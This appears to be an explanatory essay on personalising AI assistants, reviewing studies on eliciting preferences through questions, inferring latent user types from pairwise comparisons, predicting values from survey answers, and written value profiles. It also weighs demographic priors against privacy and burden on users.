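The experiment had 388 participants and covered three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Participants spent up to five minutes giving the system information. Some answered open-ended questions, some answered yes-or-no questions, some judged examples that GPT-4 had generated, and others wrote a paragraph about their preferences without being asked any questions. Each participant and the model then separately judged the same new examples, and Li and colleagues recorded how much probability the model gave to the participant's answers.

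Questions from GPT-4 did better than the written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons on a measure that rewards fast learning, and in six of ten on final accuracy. Yes-or-no questions did better for all three topics, though the difference for the bread question could be due to chance. For the articles topic, some participants rated real articles from a news collection. Open-ended questions did significantly better than these ratings, even when a program had picked a varied set of articles to rate.

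People also overestimated how well they had described themselves. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well their paragraphs about articles covered their preferences at 5.3, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test examples. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

The experiment had only about 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, too few to establish which kind of question is best. It also compared GPT-4's questions with a paragraph that had no follow-up. The paragraph might have worked as well as the questions if people could have seen the model's first few mistakes and added to what they wrote.

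### Inferring a type from a few comparisons

Choosing between two options can be easier than describing one's tastes. Developers already train chatbots this way, by showing people pairs of answers and using their choices to train a reward model, which tends to score the preferred answers higher. The usual reward model gives an answer the same score for every user. If half the users prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, the best it can do is score both equally, which reflects neither group's preference.

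Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a hidden variable, z, for the kind of user. The probability that this user prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A, z) / (e^r(A, z) + e^r(B, z))

where r(A, z) is the score of answer A for users of type z. If a long answer scores one point higher than a short one for some users and one point lower for others, the model predicts each user's choice correctly 73 per cent of the time. A model with a single set of scores would be right half the time.

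The system learns the types itself. An encoder reads a few of a user's comparisons and estimates a range of likely values for z, and another part uses z to predict the user's other choices. Training improves the two parts together, and penalises the encoder for moving its estimate far from a starting point shared by all users. The system therefore treats a user much like the average user when her comparisons reveal little, without needing to know her age or sex.

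The table shows how often models based on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted choices correctly.

| Simulated users | Same scores for everybody | With an inferred type |
|---|---|---|
| Two users who rank pets differently (pairs they disagree about) | 63% | 100% |
| Two users, one who values helpfulness and one who values honesty | 50% | 75% |
| Four users with different priorities | 53% | 61% |

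These users were artificial. Poddar and colleagues created the ones in the last two rows from ratings of the answers' qualities, and removed the pairs on which all of them agreed. Removing those pairs makes the test very hard for a model with one set of scores. Accuracy also fell sharply when the number of types rose from two to four, and real people differ in far more than four ways. The experiment shows that the method can find a few clear types when they exist, but not that it would predict real people this well.

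It does offer some evidence about noisy answers. The inferred types still helped when the researchers reversed a quarter of a user's answers, especially when the system had more answers. When they reversed half, the answers contained no information, and the system did about as well as the model with one set of scores.

The range of likely values for z also helps with choosing questions. The two pet lovers agree about the best and worst pets but disagree about the two in between, so only a question comparing the middle two can show which user is answering. Poddar and colleagues select the questions whose answers would tell the system most about z. In simulated robot tasks where users had their own preferred objects or destinations, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions. They suggest that the method could also work for chatbots.

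An assistant could apply the same principle to the stranger. If nearly everyone enjoys a meal with friends, asking her whether she does wastes time, even if the question sounds personal.

### Predicting some values from others

Even a good set of questions can't cover every choice an assistant will have to make. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well some of a person's values predict the rest. The researchers turned the World Values Survey answers of about 93,000 people into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model read up to 200 of one person's statements, then tried to pick that person's answers to 39 other questions. Models from 2024, without special training, identified a person's broad position, such as agreement or disagreement, about 55 to 65 per cent of the time.

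The table compares two of these models with simpler methods, on both broad positions and the exact answers.

| Method | Broad position | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer for everybody | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
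| Llama 3.1 8B trained on the survey, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

When given 200 statements about a person's values, GPT-4o did worse than a program that ignored the person. It predicted exact answers less accurately than it had with demographics alone. The statements were informative, but GPT-4o didn't use them well. A program that looked for other respondents with similar views used them to score almost 9 points higher than always guessing the most common answer.

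Training largely solved this problem. The small Llama model, trained on 1,600 people per question, slightly outperformed the search for similar respondents, which used the whole training pool. When the search was limited to 1,600 people, its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of answer, was 62.4 per cent, compared with 67.7 per cent for the trained model.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a version on demographic descriptions alone. It identified broad positions 67.4 per cent of the time, 2.4 points better than giving everybody the most common answer. A comparable version trained on values and given 200 statements reached about 73.5 per cent. Demographics helped, but much less than a person's other opinions did.

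Two hundred statements are a lot to collect from someone who wants a dinner suggestion. With 50 statements, GPT-4o identified 60.6 per cent of broad positions, about the same as with demographics alone. This is the best argument here for using a demographic prior with new users, since a few facts are much quicker to collect than 50 statements. But both results are below the 65.0 per cent achieved by guessing the most common answers, so a developer with access to survey answers would do better to start every new user with those.

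### Profiles written in words

A system can also summarise what it has learned about a person. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model reads a person's earlier ratings and writes a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain them. A profile based on ratings of offensive comments might mention a high tolerance for swearing. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, uses the profile to predict how the person will rate something new.

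The researchers measured how much useful information the profile keeps. They compared the average prediction loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real answer) with and without information about the person:

share kept = (loss with nothing − loss with profile) / (loss with nothing − loss with all ratings)

For example, a model might give the real answer a probability of 60 per cent with no information about the person, 70 per cent with all the person's earlier ratings and 67 per cent with the profile. The profile then keeps about 72 per cent of the information in the ratings. In the four largest datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70 per cent. In one of the four, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value or duty, such as respect for autonomy, as a separate rater, so that dataset contains no individual people.

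Profiles were more informative than demographics in four of the five datasets that included both. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where the demographics included political affiliation, which is close to an opinion. Using a profile together with demographics generally worked best, so group membership was still useful.

The researchers also sorted people into a few clusters, each with one shared profile. Four clusters predicted political opinions better than grouping people by ideology did, and two clusters predicted judgements of toxic language better than grouping people by country. The political clusters closely matched the split between liberals and conservatives, even though the system was not given anyone's ideology. Every demographic group was split between the two toxicity clusters, which mostly reflected how sensitive people were to offensive language, so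 a developer who compared only age groups or countries would have missed this difference.

Another advantage of a written profile over a list of numbers like z is that its owner can read it. If the stranger's profile says that she "prefers familiar food", she can delete the phrase. Deleting it is useful only if the predictions depend on the words in a sensible way. To test that, the researchers gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. For instance, one profile stressed the collective good and the other individual liberty, and one set predicted that the person would condemn refusing a vaccine, while the other predicted approval. Gemini matched them correctly between 80 and 96 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

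This suggests that changing a profile would usually change the predictions in the expected direction. But a language model did the matching, and Sorensen and colleagues proposed letting people edit their profiles but did not test the idea. The participant who changed his mind about email addresses suggests that people's edits can introduce mistakes as well as remove them. If a corrected profile conflicts with later choices, an assistant could ask about the conflict instead of silently overruling either one.

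Sorensen and colleagues also give a moral argument for value profiles. People don't choose where they are born, but they can choose at least some of their values, so it may be easier to justify treating someone according to values she endorses. This is close to Eidelson's view that we should respect how people have shaped their lives. The argument works only if she endorses the values in her profile, which is another reason to show it to her.

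### Limiting the demographic prior

An assistant can keep using what it knows about groups while it learns about an individual. In the weighting formula, the group counts for less as ratings accumulate. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) builds a related idea into a reward model with hidden user types. What the system has inferred about a user affects the scores strongly when her preferences are clear and weakly when they are uncertain. When they are uncertain, the system falls back on what it learned from users in general, though a developer could use a demographic prior instead.

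The ask-or-guess rule depends on the probability that a guess is right, so an assistant that outputs only "Polish" can't apply it. The probability also has to be accurate, because an overconfident assistant asks too few questions. If a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and the assistant estimates that 90 per cent of the group prefer Polish food, it will guess whenever asking has a loss above 0.10. If only 70 per cent prefer it, the expected loss from guessing is actually 0.30. When asking has a loss of 0.20, the assistant therefore does 0.10 worse on average by guessing.

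Sorensen and colleagues found that their trained models were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 70 per cent were right about 70 per cent of the time. Models without this training may need more care. Li and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for yes-or-no predictions, but it sometimes gave the same answer for every example in a test, so they asked it for probabilities instead.

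A stricter limit is to use group membership only when the user volunteers it. Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, call this a participatory system. It guarantees that people who withhold their group get predictions at least as accurate, on average, as those from a model trained without group information. It also guarantees that people who report their group get more accurate predictions, on average, than if they had withheld it.

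The earlier film example with young and older viewers shows how this can help. The model without age and sex made 50 mistakes, and the model with both made 24, all about young women. If users can choose between the models, young men and older women gain by reporting their age and sex, while young women do better by withholding theirs. Older men get the correct prediction either way. With these choices, the system makes no mistakes.

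Users can't be expected to work out how much a piece of information would improve the system's accuracy, so the system shows them the expected gain before they decide whether to share it. It also drops requests for information that wouldn't improve accuracy. In some versions, people can reveal one attribute at a time, such as their sex but not their age.

Joren and colleagues point out that a system breaks the first guarantee if it guesses the group of someone who has kept it private. If a young woman withholds her age and sex, but the system guesses them correctly and uses the model that includes them, she gets the wrong prediction she wanted to avoid. A wrong guess could be even worse. An assistant that infers a user's race from her taste in soup has the same fault, even if its settings let her withhold her race.

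In the film example, if everyone who benefits from reporting does so, the system can infer that those who stay silent are either young women or older men. Silence therefore protects people better when some of those who would benefit from reporting also stay silent.

### Burden, privacy and missing information

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people generally found answering GPT-4's questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so, especially when they could answer yes or no or judge an example. But they were paid participants who had agreed to spend five minutes on the task. Someone who only wants to know where to eat might give up after two questions. The two-hour interviews in the study by Park and colleagues raised accuracy by about ten percentage points compared with guessing the most common answer, which could be worthwhile for a long-term assistant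 but not for choosing one restaurant.

Questions could also shift the preferences they are meant to measure. Li and colleagues compared the later judgements of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and saw no shift. But five minutes of questions about articles or email addresses may be too little to reveal one. An assistant that talks to someone about politics every day has more opportunity to change her mind.

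Privacy is harder to protect, because the information that predicts preferences best is often more sensitive than a person's age or sex. A profile of the stranger's views on religion, migration and divorce would interest an employer or a political campaign. Jiang and colleagues warn that systems tailored to people's values could be used to manipulate their political opinions. Li and colleagues note that even a little information about someone can sometimes reveal other personal characteristics. So an assistant that stops using demographics to avoid stereotyping may collect more sensitive information instead.

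Clusters could partly protect the stranger's privacy, since the assistant could store only which of eight shared profiles fits them best. For political opinions and toxic language, Sorensen and colleagues found that eight clusters predicted about as well as individual profiles. In the other two large datasets, the clusters kept much less of the information. The accuracy lost by protecting privacy this way therefore depends on the subject.

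A new user has no history that a system could use to assign them to a cluster or build a profile. Poddar and colleagues' system needed answers to between two and eight questions from a fixed set, but its simulated users belonged to a few known types. Poddar and colleagues would like future systems to learn from ordinary conversation instead. That would spare new users a questionnaire, though it might take longer to reveal anything useful. The experiments by Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether real conversations made predictions more accurate.

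Any profile also leaves things out, and the model has to fill the gaps. In the ExpertIVS experiment by Wang and colleagues, demographics helped the model predict a missing area of a person's values. Its accuracy ranged from 71 per cent for questions about security to 42 per cent for questions about postmaterialist values, which put goals such as free speech above economic and physical security. Across countries, it ranged from 68 per cent in Britain to 49 per cent in Kenya. The model was most accurate where most people gave similar answers, so part of its success probably came from giving the common answer rather than working out what the individual valued.

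The gaps may also lead to a new kind of stereotype. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several different values can explain the same ratings, and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. If the stranger says she supports stricter environmental laws, a model might describe her as a "secular progressive" and then predict that she never goes to church, when she might care about the environment because of her faith. That prediction treats her as a typical member of a group the model assigned her to, even though it doesn't use her age, sex or country.

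A profile could reduce this risk by separating what she has said from what the model has inferred, and by giving a probability for each inference. The profile would list "supports stricter environmental laws" as her own statement and "probably not religious" as a guess she can reject. The assistant could leave the guess unused until it mattered, and then ask her whether it was right.
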